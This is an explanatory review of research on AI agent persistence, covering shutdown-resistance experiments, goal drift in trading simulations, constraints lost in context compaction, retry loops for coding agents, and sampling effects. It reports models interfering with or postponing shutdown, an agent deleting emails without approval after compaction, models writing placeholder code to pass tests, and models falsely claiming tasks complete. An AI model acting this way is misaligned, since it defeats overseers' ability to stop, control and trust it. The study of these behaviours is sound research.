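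### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the models saw a message saying that the next request would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown and went on to the remaining problems, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. It might have been protecting itself, as the blackmailing models seemed to be, or it might have been trying to finish the maths, which it had also been told to do.

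Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, compares these explanations by rewriting the instructions. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times with each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

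| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instructions also say that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

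The 7% looks worse than it is, partly because the model wasn't told to accept a shutdown in that version. The strict measure also counted harmless responses, such as submitting the answers early, as failures, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

Ranking the instructions also does not fully explain the rise from 84% to 100%. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes issued no command because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Their new wording told the model how to comply, by continuing to request problems, as well as how much compliance mattered. Still, the model's written reasoning supports their explanation. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

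Threatening to wipe the model made no difference, although a survival drive should have appeared most clearly there. o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs with the same wording, which the researchers had written for Gemini. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A mild preference for survival could also have gone undetected, because a model that suspects the task is a puzzle may not believe that anyone is going to wipe it.

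*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later Palisade study of thirteen models, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it to rank the shutdown above "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2%.

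Ambiguity doesn't easily explain Grok 4's resistance, because an instruction to shut down even with the task unfinished leaves little to misunderstand. A strong drive to survive doesn't fit well either, since adding one more sentence to the prompt removed nearly all of the resistance. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in Google DeepMind's environment than DeepMind's own wording did, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from small differences in phrasing.

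Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks. They object that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one is little evidence of what caused the behaviour.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made a stronger objection, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown because it has problems left to solve is already reasoning in the way people worry about, and that the extra sentence shows only that it currently gives more weight to instructions. Others replied that this reasoning depends on a task somebody assigned, and that a system whose goals and limits people can set in plain language is much safer than one with goals of its own. The two sides largely agree about the experiment but disagree about how reassuring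 it is, because if every assigned task supplies a new reason to avoid shutdown, the behaviour can recur without any goal lasting from one session to the next.

### Requests to stop that a model can verify

A model may also ignore a request to stop because it doubts who sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions. It gave seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could ask to have the digital signature checked to confirm that the request came from the operator.

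With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. The rates for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol never exceeded 0.3%, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

The researchers also ran both benchmarks without giving the models a way to check who sent the shutdown request. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0% of these tests and Qwen in 47.5%. Fable 5 always stopped when it could check. A drive to keep running should not depend on whether the model can check a signature, so doubt about the sender better explains Fable 5's failures. However, the checking procedure listed stopping as an available action, which may account for some of the improvement. In another test, the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file that the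 agent read during its work. The agent should ignore such a request. Fable 5 stopped in 1 of 32 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped in 26.

Doubt about the request doesn't explain every failure, since 60.8% of the failures in developer sessions came after the check had confirmed it. Kimi K3 once confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When warned that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop at once, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly. Such replies look like persistence towards the goal in the prompt. Other failures look like slips. In 18.5% of the annotated failures in developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

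Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the context window. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent a request from being sent.

### A fund manager with one goal

The shutdown tests examine one or a few decisions, whereas Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, examined whether an agent keeps its goal over a long task. The *system prompt*, the operator's opening instructions, assigned the model the role of portfolio manager at a fictional firm called Apex Capital, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the model read the latest news and prices and bought or sold shares. The available shares fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the agent could not pursue both goals with the same money.

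The main measure compares the agent with itself. Let φ_b be the share of its budget that it invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, and φ_e the same share in the test. Then

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative.

If an agent normally invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal but invests 60% that way in the test, its drift score is 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. A second measure covers failures to sell shares bought for an earlier goal.

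In one experiment, an agent told to pursue either profit or low emissions received emails and news articles favoring the other goal over 30 quarters, but none ordered a change. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. As in the shutdown tests, a clearer instruction removed much of what looked like a failure to hold a goal. A manager who changes course after complaints from the fund's own stakeholders may also be trying to do what the firm wants.

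In another experiment, the agent's goal was to minimise emissions, but the prompt told it to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to that goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, which took more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the right purchases after the switch in all 240 runs and left only a few old shares unsold in the hardest condition. In general, the agents were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

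The instructions stayed in the context window the whole time. Fixed text was therefore not enough to keep the end fixed.

### Copying past actions

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues began by replacing the record of the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores were much lower, so the distance between the instructions and the current step explains little of the drift.

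Next, they kept the messages that the agent had received but replaced all its responses with a nonsense sentence. An agent that continued the pattern would produce more nonsense and buy nothing, which gives the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense responses, and most in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment. The researchers call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Nonsense might also confuse a model in ways that ordinary purchases don't.

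Finally, they swapped the records of the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong purchases for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase. Most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

Copying of this kind can look like persistence or drift, depending on what the record contains. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent repeats last quarter's kind of purchase with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows its instructions. If it has always bought profitable shares and its instructions are to maximise profits, it will obey them every time. If the instructions then change to minimising emissions, the probability that it is still buying the old kind of shares in the tenth quarter after the change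 is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An agent that never copies would have switched at once, but nobody could have told the two apart before the change.

This may be why the agents with the more emphatic prompt resisted 30 quarters of emails so well and then had trouble switching. When they only had to resist pressure, they could keep acting in line with their goal by repeating what they had done in the first few quarters.

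### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with several models from 2025 and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. The newer models showed essentially no drift from the profit goal over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted towards environmental shares. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although they were still instructed to maximise profits. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profits.

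This is better evidence of copying than Arike and colleagues had, because Qwen3-235B had resisted the same kind of pressure when the record was its own. The change must have come from the record of another model's purchases. The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation, where the model sorted patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen3-235B clearly inherited the drift that pressure had caused.

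Some of the measured drift came from models not selling shares they already held. In one run, Qwen3-235B stated the correct goal and spent its new money accordingly, but kept its old shares because it had "no explicit sell orders". GPT-5-mini behaved similarly until the researchers stated in the prompt that the whole budget included existing investments.

### Instructions lost in a summary

On very long tasks, the instructions may not stay in the context window. When the window is nearly full, many scaffolds have a model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. This is called *compaction*, and it can accidentally delete parts of the prompt.

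Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when a short message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out (37%).

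The researchers also restored the constraint in the first message after compaction and left everything else the same. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the constraint had been restraining the agent before it went missing, but the summary must have changed something else too. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

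The same thing happens to more capable models on tasks that take hours. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no solution that derived from the original or wrapped it. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Models varied greatly, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. (The lost rules did not start the cheating in these runs, which began before the first compaction.)

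The agents still kept working on the program. Their scores on this task hardly depended on how often the scaffold compacted the context, probably because they could reread the half-finished program from disk. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

An agent can recover its goal from its own unfinished work. If someone deleted the opening instructions and the agent kept working, they might conclude that the model itself held the goal, when it was reading the goal from its files. A prohibition usually leaves no such trace in the files, so the agent can continue the task after losing the limits on how to do it.

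### Deleting, replacing or contradicting the instructions

An experimenter can deliberately change the instructions in the middle of a run, as compaction does by accident. The table shows what to expect if the goal exists only in the instructions, if the agent is copying its record (including summaries, notes and files), or if training put the goal into the weights.

| Change | Goal only in instructions | Copying the record | Goal in the weights |
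|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the instructions | Stops or asks what to do | Continues | Continues |
| Delete the instructions and the record | Stops or asks what to do | Stops or asks what to do | Continues |
| Replace the instructions | Switches | Continues for a while | Continues, or returns to the old goal later |

The second row is the most informative, but it needs to be compared with a run in which the same model never received the original instructions. A model that knows only that it manages a fund may well pursue profits, because that is what fund managers do. The comparison shows whether the earlier goal makes any difference.

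If only the instructions are deleted, a model might still work out the goal from the record of its past actions and pursue it intelligently. Blocking the usual route to the goal would help distinguish this from copying. A model that is only copying should repeat its old actions or get stuck, while one that has inferred the goal should look for another route.

Menon and colleagues ran the replacement test, but without blocking a route. After a model had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original system prompt so that it appeared to have been told to minimise emissions all along. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length first. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It mistook its earlier purchases for errors because they were the only remaining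 trace of the old goal, although they had followed its original instructions perfectly.

Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept buying profitable shares. But Qwen3-235B also continued GPT-4o mini's environmental purchases when it had been instructed to maximise profits. It tended to stick to whatever the record contained, as expected if it was copying the record rather than attached to profits.

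We learn less from contradicting the instructions. When a user asked for low emissions immediately after a system prompt that asked for profits, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had switched goals easily when the system prompt changed. So the result seems to reflect whose instructions a model puts first rather than how firmly it holds a goal.

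None of these experiments deleted a goal together with every copy of it, so the second row of the table remains a prediction.

### Otto's notebook

There is a serious objection to the view that a goal in the prompt is not fully the agent's own. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Someone with a good memory would have believed that the museum was at that address before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because he always has it with him, consults it routinely and trusts its contents. The philosopher Brie Gertler describes this claim about beliefs as more contentious than the other part of their argument,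 that a device such as a calculator can be part of a person's thinking.

A context window fits this description even better than a notebook in one way, because a model needs its context to produce every token, while Otto can act without looking anything up. Someone else usually writes the prompt, but the goal can still be the agent's own, as with a persona's goals.

The objection weakens the conclusion that the deletion test supports. If a thief steals Otto's notebook, Otto can no longer find the museum, but that doesn't mean he never knew where it was. Similarly, if an agent's goal disappears when its instructions are deleted, this shows that the system kept the goal in its instructions, not that it had no goal.

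This seems right for the model and its context together, and their reroutes are not false positives. They become false positives when someone takes them as evidence about the model alone, since the same weights can pursue the opposite goal in another session. There is no reason to expect either goal in a new session without the instructions.

Clark and Chalmers's argument also depends on reliability. An instruction is a poor candidate for part of an agent's mind if the next summary is likely to omit it, or if Qwen3-235B overrides it whenever it conflicts with the record of past actions. By their standard, that record may sometimes be a more reliable part of such an agent than the goal its operator wrote.

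The weights, rather than any single prompt, supply a readiness to take up whatever task the text contains and finish it. This is roughly the drive to complete tasks that Palisade's researchers describe. Deleting one instruction would not remove it, because it would return with the next task. In the shutdown tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown every time once they had submitted their answers, so resistance in that setting seems to have depended on having an unfinished task.

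## Retry loops around coding agents and a Battleship player

A task in the prompt keeps an agent working only until the model decides that it has finished. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as the usual way for a coding agent's run to end. In one run described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max was given a whole research project but stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but run no experiments, and it wrote that it was ready for its next instruction.

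The simplest way to keep a coding agent working is to have a second program restart it whenever it stops. The combination can look like a persistent agent even if the model inside it stops after a few minutes every time.

### The Ralph loop

The best-known program of this kind is one line long. The software developer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published it in July 2025 and named it after a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*:

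`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The first part means "repeat forever". On each round, the line sends the text of a file called PROMPT.md to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and waits for the agent to exit. Then it sends the same text again. With Huntley's prompts, a round goes roughly as follows:

1. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model has no record of the previous round.
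2. The model reads the specifications and a plan file, which lists the remaining work in order of priority, and picks the most important item.
3. It searches the existing code to check that the item is really missing, writes it and runs the tests.
4. If the tests pass, it updates the plan and saves the changes in Git, a system that keeps every earlier version of the code.
5. The session ends and the loop starts another.

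Huntley recommends giving the model one item per round because he finds that results get worse as the context window fills. He also has the model write down why each test matters, since later sessions won't have that reasoning in their context. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, he reports using the technique to build a programming language called Cursed.

Suppose one session tries to fix a bug, fails, and records the failure in the plan. The next session reads the note and fixes the bug another way. This looks like a clear pass on the varying-means test. The new method did come from the model, but without the loop there would have been no second session, and without the plan file that session would not have known what had already failed. (Whether such files belong to the agent is the same question as with Otto's notebook.)

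The files are an imperfect memory. Huntley describes the agent searching the code, missing something it wrote in an earlier session, and writing it again. Part of the persistence behind Cursed also came from Huntley, who did a lot of the steering himself. He watched the output for bad habits, changed the prompt to correct them, threw out the plan several times, and decided when to revert broken code to an older version.

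### What ends the run

Huntley's one-line loop has no stopping condition, so it would keep sending the prompt after the last item on the plan was finished. The loop contains no information about the goal. The work gets its direction from the prompt, the model and what Huntley calls backpressure, meaning anything that automatically rejects bad code, such as a test or a compiler.

Later versions add stopping conditions. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code with almost 200,000 installs, blocks the model's attempt to end the session and sends the prompt again. It therefore works within one session, whereas Huntley's loop starts a new one each time. The plugin stops when the model outputs a phrase the user has chosen, such as "DONE", or after a set number of rounds. The instructions in *Ralph Loop Command* forbid the model from falsely declaring the work complete to escape the loop.

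Claude Code now has a built-in goal mode in which a second model decides whether the first should keep working. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this second, smaller model reads the user's condition and the conversation after each turn, and judges whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the first model gets the reason and starts another turn. The second model can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what the first has shown in the conversation. Users who want a stricter check can have a script decide instead.

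In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the company's own version of the Ralph loop. The feature seems to work mainly by adding prompts at the end of a turn. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the scaffold stores the objective with the conversation and starts another turn when the agent is idle. The working model may declare the objective complete itself, but its instructions require it to check the files, test results or other evidence first. A budget limits how long the run can last.

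Both goal modes depend on the model continuing to act. Codex doesn't automatically start another turn if the model used no tools in the last one, and Claude Code stops after several turns in a row without tool use. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing loops, similarly recommends a separate stopping condition for lack of progress. In its example, the agent stops after two rounds without progress, even if it has turns left.

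The check affects what the whole system works towards. If a loop runs until all tests pass, the model can end it by writing placeholder code that passes them, leaving the user without working software. Huntley found that Claude tended to write placeholders, and his prompt forbids them in capital letters. If a faulty test can never pass, the loop continues after the software is finished. With a good check, the loop really does pursue the user's goal by whatever means the model comes up with, but it would pursue something else just as persistently if the check were poor.

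### A model that stops every time

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes how the judge in goal mode sends Claude back to work each time it tries to stop. The log of a long run may therefore contain dozens of attempts to finish. Suppose a model ends its session after 10 minutes every time, and a loop keeps it running for 12 hours. The total working time is

72 sessions × 10 minutes = 720 minutes.

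Another model might work for the same 720 minutes in a single session. Someone who saw only the finished code and the total time could not tell the two models apart, although the first stopped on its own 72 times and the second only once.

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outer loop helps coding agents. The agents attempted 112 large programming tasks, each made up of parts that depend on earlier parts, with and without a loop that continued unfinished work. With the loop, the share of tasks completed rose from 17.0% to 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 13.4% to 18.8% in Codex and from 4.5% to 7.1% in mini-swe-agent, a much simpler scaffold. Every model that completed any tasks did better with the loop. Qwen2.5-72B completed none either way, so a loop can't make up for a lack of skill.

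The same study reports success rates of 7.8% for a Ralph loop, 17.6% for Claude Code's goal mode and 20.6% for Codex's. None of the exact percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 112, so the loops probably ran on different sets of tasks. The rates are therefore poor evidence about which loop is better.

### A Battleship player in four layers

A scaffold can also supply most of the skill. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, studied this with a version of Battleship, the game of firing at hidden ships on a grid. The ships cover 14 squares of an eight-by-eight board. The player has 40 shots and can ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. The information it gets back has a 10% error rate.

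They built a player out of four layers, each added to the ones before:

1. *Belief tracking.* The program maintains 500 possible arrangements of the ships and updates them after every observation. It fires at the square most likely to contain a ship and asks no questions.
2. *Planning.* The program simulates possible shots and questions one step ahead, and prefers those that should rule out the most arrangements. It divides its questions between the early game, when it needs to find the right region, and the late game, when it needs to finish off the ships.
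3. *Symbolic reflection.* The program keeps track of how well its predictions are going and can switch to one of several prewritten changes of tactics.
4. *Language-model revision.* When the program would change tactics, it can ask a small language model to write the change instead.

The third layer computes its confidence as

c = 1 − ½(average prediction error + average calibration error),

where both averages give more weight to recent turns. By default, the program changes tactics only if c stays below 0.72 for at least two turns, it hasn't made another change in the last few turns, and a simulation predicts that the new tactics will help. For the main test of the fourth layer, Jung and Son raised the threshold to 1, so that low confidence was hardly ever the obstacle. The other conditions still had to hold, and the program called the language model on only 4.3% of turns.

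They also had four language models play alone, with no program to track the possible arrangements or choose moves. Every player played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

| Player | Turns with a language-model call | Games won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking only | 0% | 50.0% | 37–63% |
| Planning added | 0% | 74.1% | 61–84% |
| Reflection added but switched off | 0% | 57.4% | 44–70% |
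| Reflection switched on | 0% | 55.6% | 42–68% |
| Language-model revision added | 4.3% | 53.7% | 41–66% |
| Gemma 3n alone | 100% | 0% | 0–7% |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 100% | 0% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% | 19–43% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% | 65–87% |

Planning raised the number of wins from 27 to 40 without using a language model. The intervals for these two players overlap slightly, between 61.1% and 62.9%, although Jung and Son describe them as non-overlapping. A standard test still gives a p-value of about 0.01, so planning probably helped. However, that test treats the 54 games as independent, even though the players met each board three times.

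The effects of the later layers are harder to judge. The version with the reflection layer won less often than the planning version even with reflection switched off, probably because it also had different rules for asking questions. It asked about 8 per game, while the planning version asked about 12. The fair comparison for the language model is therefore the same program with revision switched off. That program won 31 games, and the version with the language model won 29. Over 18 games, the version with the language model had won 61.1%, against 50.0% without it. With samples this small, the language model's revisions could have helped a little, hurt a little or made no difference.

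In one game, the Battleship program changed tactics on turns 2, 12 and 15 with reflection switched on, and won. With reflection switched off, it used up all 40 shots on the same board and lost. The program made each change by comparing some numbers with fixed thresholds and picking from a list, but a spectator might well think it had realised its approach was failing and thought of a better one. On other boards, the same mechanism interrupted tactics that were already working.

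### The same skill from a program or a model

The planning program won 40 games and GPT-5-mini won 42. Nobody could tell from these results that the first player was a handwritten program with no language model and the second was a language model with almost no program. If a company described both as "AI agents", a customer might wrongly credit a language model with the planning program's skill. Someone who had read only about the planning program might wrongly credit a handwritten program with GPT-5-mini's skill.

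Jung and Son conclude that a language model had only a small remaining role in their layered player. This is true of their design, which used a small model and let it act only when the program allowed. The experiment doesn't show what a better model would have contributed on the other 95.7% of turns. Jung and Son also note that Battleship suits this sort of program unusually well, because a computer can easily list possible arrangements and calculate which question would be most informative.

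A model and a program may also do much better together. Alone, Llama 4 Scout won no games and had an F1 score of 0.353, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ship squares without wasting shots. In earlier work by Grand and colleagues, the same model reached 0.764 with a fuller program for tracking beliefs and choosing moves. That work used a different set of boards, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but crediting either the model or the program with the whole result would make little sense.

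Jung and Son could measure what planning contributed because they could remove it without changing the rest of the player. The planning program and GPT-5-mini win about equally often, but changing the goal would reveal a difference between them. If the rules rewarded hitting empty water, GPT-5-mini could probably adapt after reading a new instruction, while the planning program would keep targeting ships until somebody rewrote it, because its goal is written into its code.

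### How long models keep going on their own

It is also a mistake to see a retry loop and assume that it accounts for all the persistence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 runs from AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models worked in the same scaffold, which let them stop whenever they chose. About 66% of the runs ended because the model stopped, and half of those stops came before it had used 32% of its time. The models differed enormously:

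| Model | Runs ended by the model | Median share of time used |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% |

Since the scaffold and tasks were the same, these differences come mostly from the models. GLM-5.2 usually worked until the deadline, although nothing forced it to continue. GPT-5.5 nearly always stopped early, but not for lack of ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improved their scores faster per hour of work than any other model. Progress is usually easier early in a run, so this measure favours models that stop early, but the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

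The models tended to stop just after submitting some work, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87% of the runs they ended themselves, the last message included a claim that the task was complete. Yet when the same model kept going in comparable runs on the same task, it gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. A model may therefore stop out of habit once it has submitted something, rather than because it has concluded that it can't improve the result.

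A model's persistence after a failed step can differ from its persistence on the whole task. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks whose reference solutions needed between about 64,000 and a million tokens of interaction. The models usually kept at a failed step until they got it right. After failing a check on one part of the work, they passed it within three more tries 84% of the time on the shortest tasks and 70% of the time on the longest.

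They were much more likely to abandon a long task than a short one. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the model had submitted a final answer, and counted those where it had achieved less than a quarter of the goals and left more than half of its permitted tool calls unused. The share was 2.4% on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest. A test that blocks one step and checks whether the model finds another way would have missed this, because a model can get round each obstacle and still stop long before the end.

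Training can change how long a model continues. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of an agent trained with different horizons, from 4K to 16K. The 4K version tended to stop too soon, while the 16K version tended to continue too long. In one task, the 16K version often had a working script but broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem. In another, the 8K version succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 steps on average, while the 16K version succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23. Eight attempts are too few to compare success rates, but the 16K version's successful runs were also longer across the benchmark. This tendency is in the weights, so it would persist in any scaffold that allowed it.

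### Persistence within a session and across restarts

A loop can hide all of these differences. EdgeBench, another benchmark that Zheng and colleagues discuss, does not let agents stop early. In such a scaffold, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 would both appear to work until the deadline. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks report how much of the available time each model used and whether the scaffold let it stop when it chose to.

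They also combined recorded runs to estimate how much a restart loop would raise scores. Whenever a model quit, they continued with another recorded run of the same model on the same task until the time ran out, and kept the best result. This raised the average AutoLab score by 4.4 points. GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.3, while models that already used most of their time generally gained less. So if GPT-5.5 works through a whole day in such a loop, most of that persistence comes from the loop, whereas the loop may contribute little to the same behavior in GLM-5.2.

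Unlike Huntley's restarts, these began each new run from scratch, without the files from the previous one. When Zheng and colleagues replaced an unfinished run with a fresh one after 10% of the time, the score fell by 5.8 points. The original run clearly contained something useful, which could have been the half-finished code, the record of failed attempts in the context window, or both.

A live experiment could separate these by giving the same model the same total time in three scaffolds. The first would accept the model's first decision to stop, the second would send it back to work in the same session, and the third would start a new session with the old files. If the model did equally well in the last two, the files would be enough to preserve its progress. If it did better in the same session, it must also have been using the record of what it had tried. The researchers would need to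 log every attempt to stop and what the model did next, because a model that finds a new approach when sent back is contributing much more than one that repeats its last answer until time runs out.

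## Random sampling and selection that look like a change of method

A restart can help even if the new session keeps nothing from the old one, because a language model's output usually varies between runs. If the model picks among several methods at random, it will use an unusual one given enough attempts, whether or not it has a record of its usual method failing. Someone who sees only the successful attempt may conclude that the model changed its method to get around an obstacle.

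### Temperature and best-of-n selection

A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the sampling software favours likely tokens. If token i has probability p_i at temperature 1, then at temperature T it has probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose for simplicity that a single token decides whether the model uses method A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*, and the model uses A every time.

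In *best-of-n* selection, a program draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that does best on some test. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. They gave the model no information about its other attempts and checked the results with each project's own tests. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the tasks. At least one of the 250 attempts solved 56%, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

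Sampling can't find a method that the model never produces. The Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved none of the competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues set them, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The selection method also has to pick out a correct answer when there is one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of maths problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. But without a checker that knew the answers, even the selection method that gained most from the extra samples improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

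### Five attempts with one method blocked

Return to the model that picks A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whatever happened before. Somebody now blocks A, while B and C still work. The chance that five independent attempts include at least one try at B or C is

1 − 0.6^5 = 0.92.

This is the general formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, with a success probability p of 0.4 and k = 5 attempts.

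Before the block, 60% of successes used method A, but afterwards none do and 75% use method B. An observer who sees only the successes will therefore conclude that the system switched methods when its usual one stopped working, even though the model's probabilities did not change.

The full log can also be misleading. If a program stops at the first success, 40% of runs succeed on the first attempt, and another 52% fail at least once with A and then succeed with B or C. A log that reads "A failed, A failed, B worked" makes it look as if the system tried its preferred method twice and then gave up on it.

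### Comparing informed and uninformed attempts

To expose the illusion, an experimenter can take runs in which the first attempt used A and failed, tell the model about the failure in half of them, and count how often the next attempt uses another method. The useful statistic is the difference

D = P(leaves A | told of the failure) − P(leaves A | not told).

If the model picks its method by independent draws, it leaves A 40% of the time whether or not it is told that A failed, so D = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If it leaves A 90% of the time when told and 40% of the time otherwise, D is 0.5, and the news of the failure accounts for more than half of the switches away from A. With 100 runs in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points, so detecting small effects takes several hundred runs. The cleanest way to get matching runs is to restart the same recorded run twice,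 which is a form of counterfactual replay.

The first method has to be the same in both conditions. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows why. In its experiments, models chose repeatedly between two options that paid out at random. With cautious sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched options after at most 3% of losses. At temperature 2, in a version where one option paid better, Gemini switched after 51% of losses and 32% of wins.

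A model that chooses at random can switch options more often after losses than after wins, which looks like a response to losing. In an invented example, a model picks the better of two options 70% of the time, regardless of earlier results. The better option pays out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Most of the model's losses come from the worse option, which it has a 70% chance of leaving on the next draw. It would therefore switch after 52.5% of losses and 35% of wins, even though neither affects its choice. Comparing switching after wins and losses separately for each option would remove this effect.

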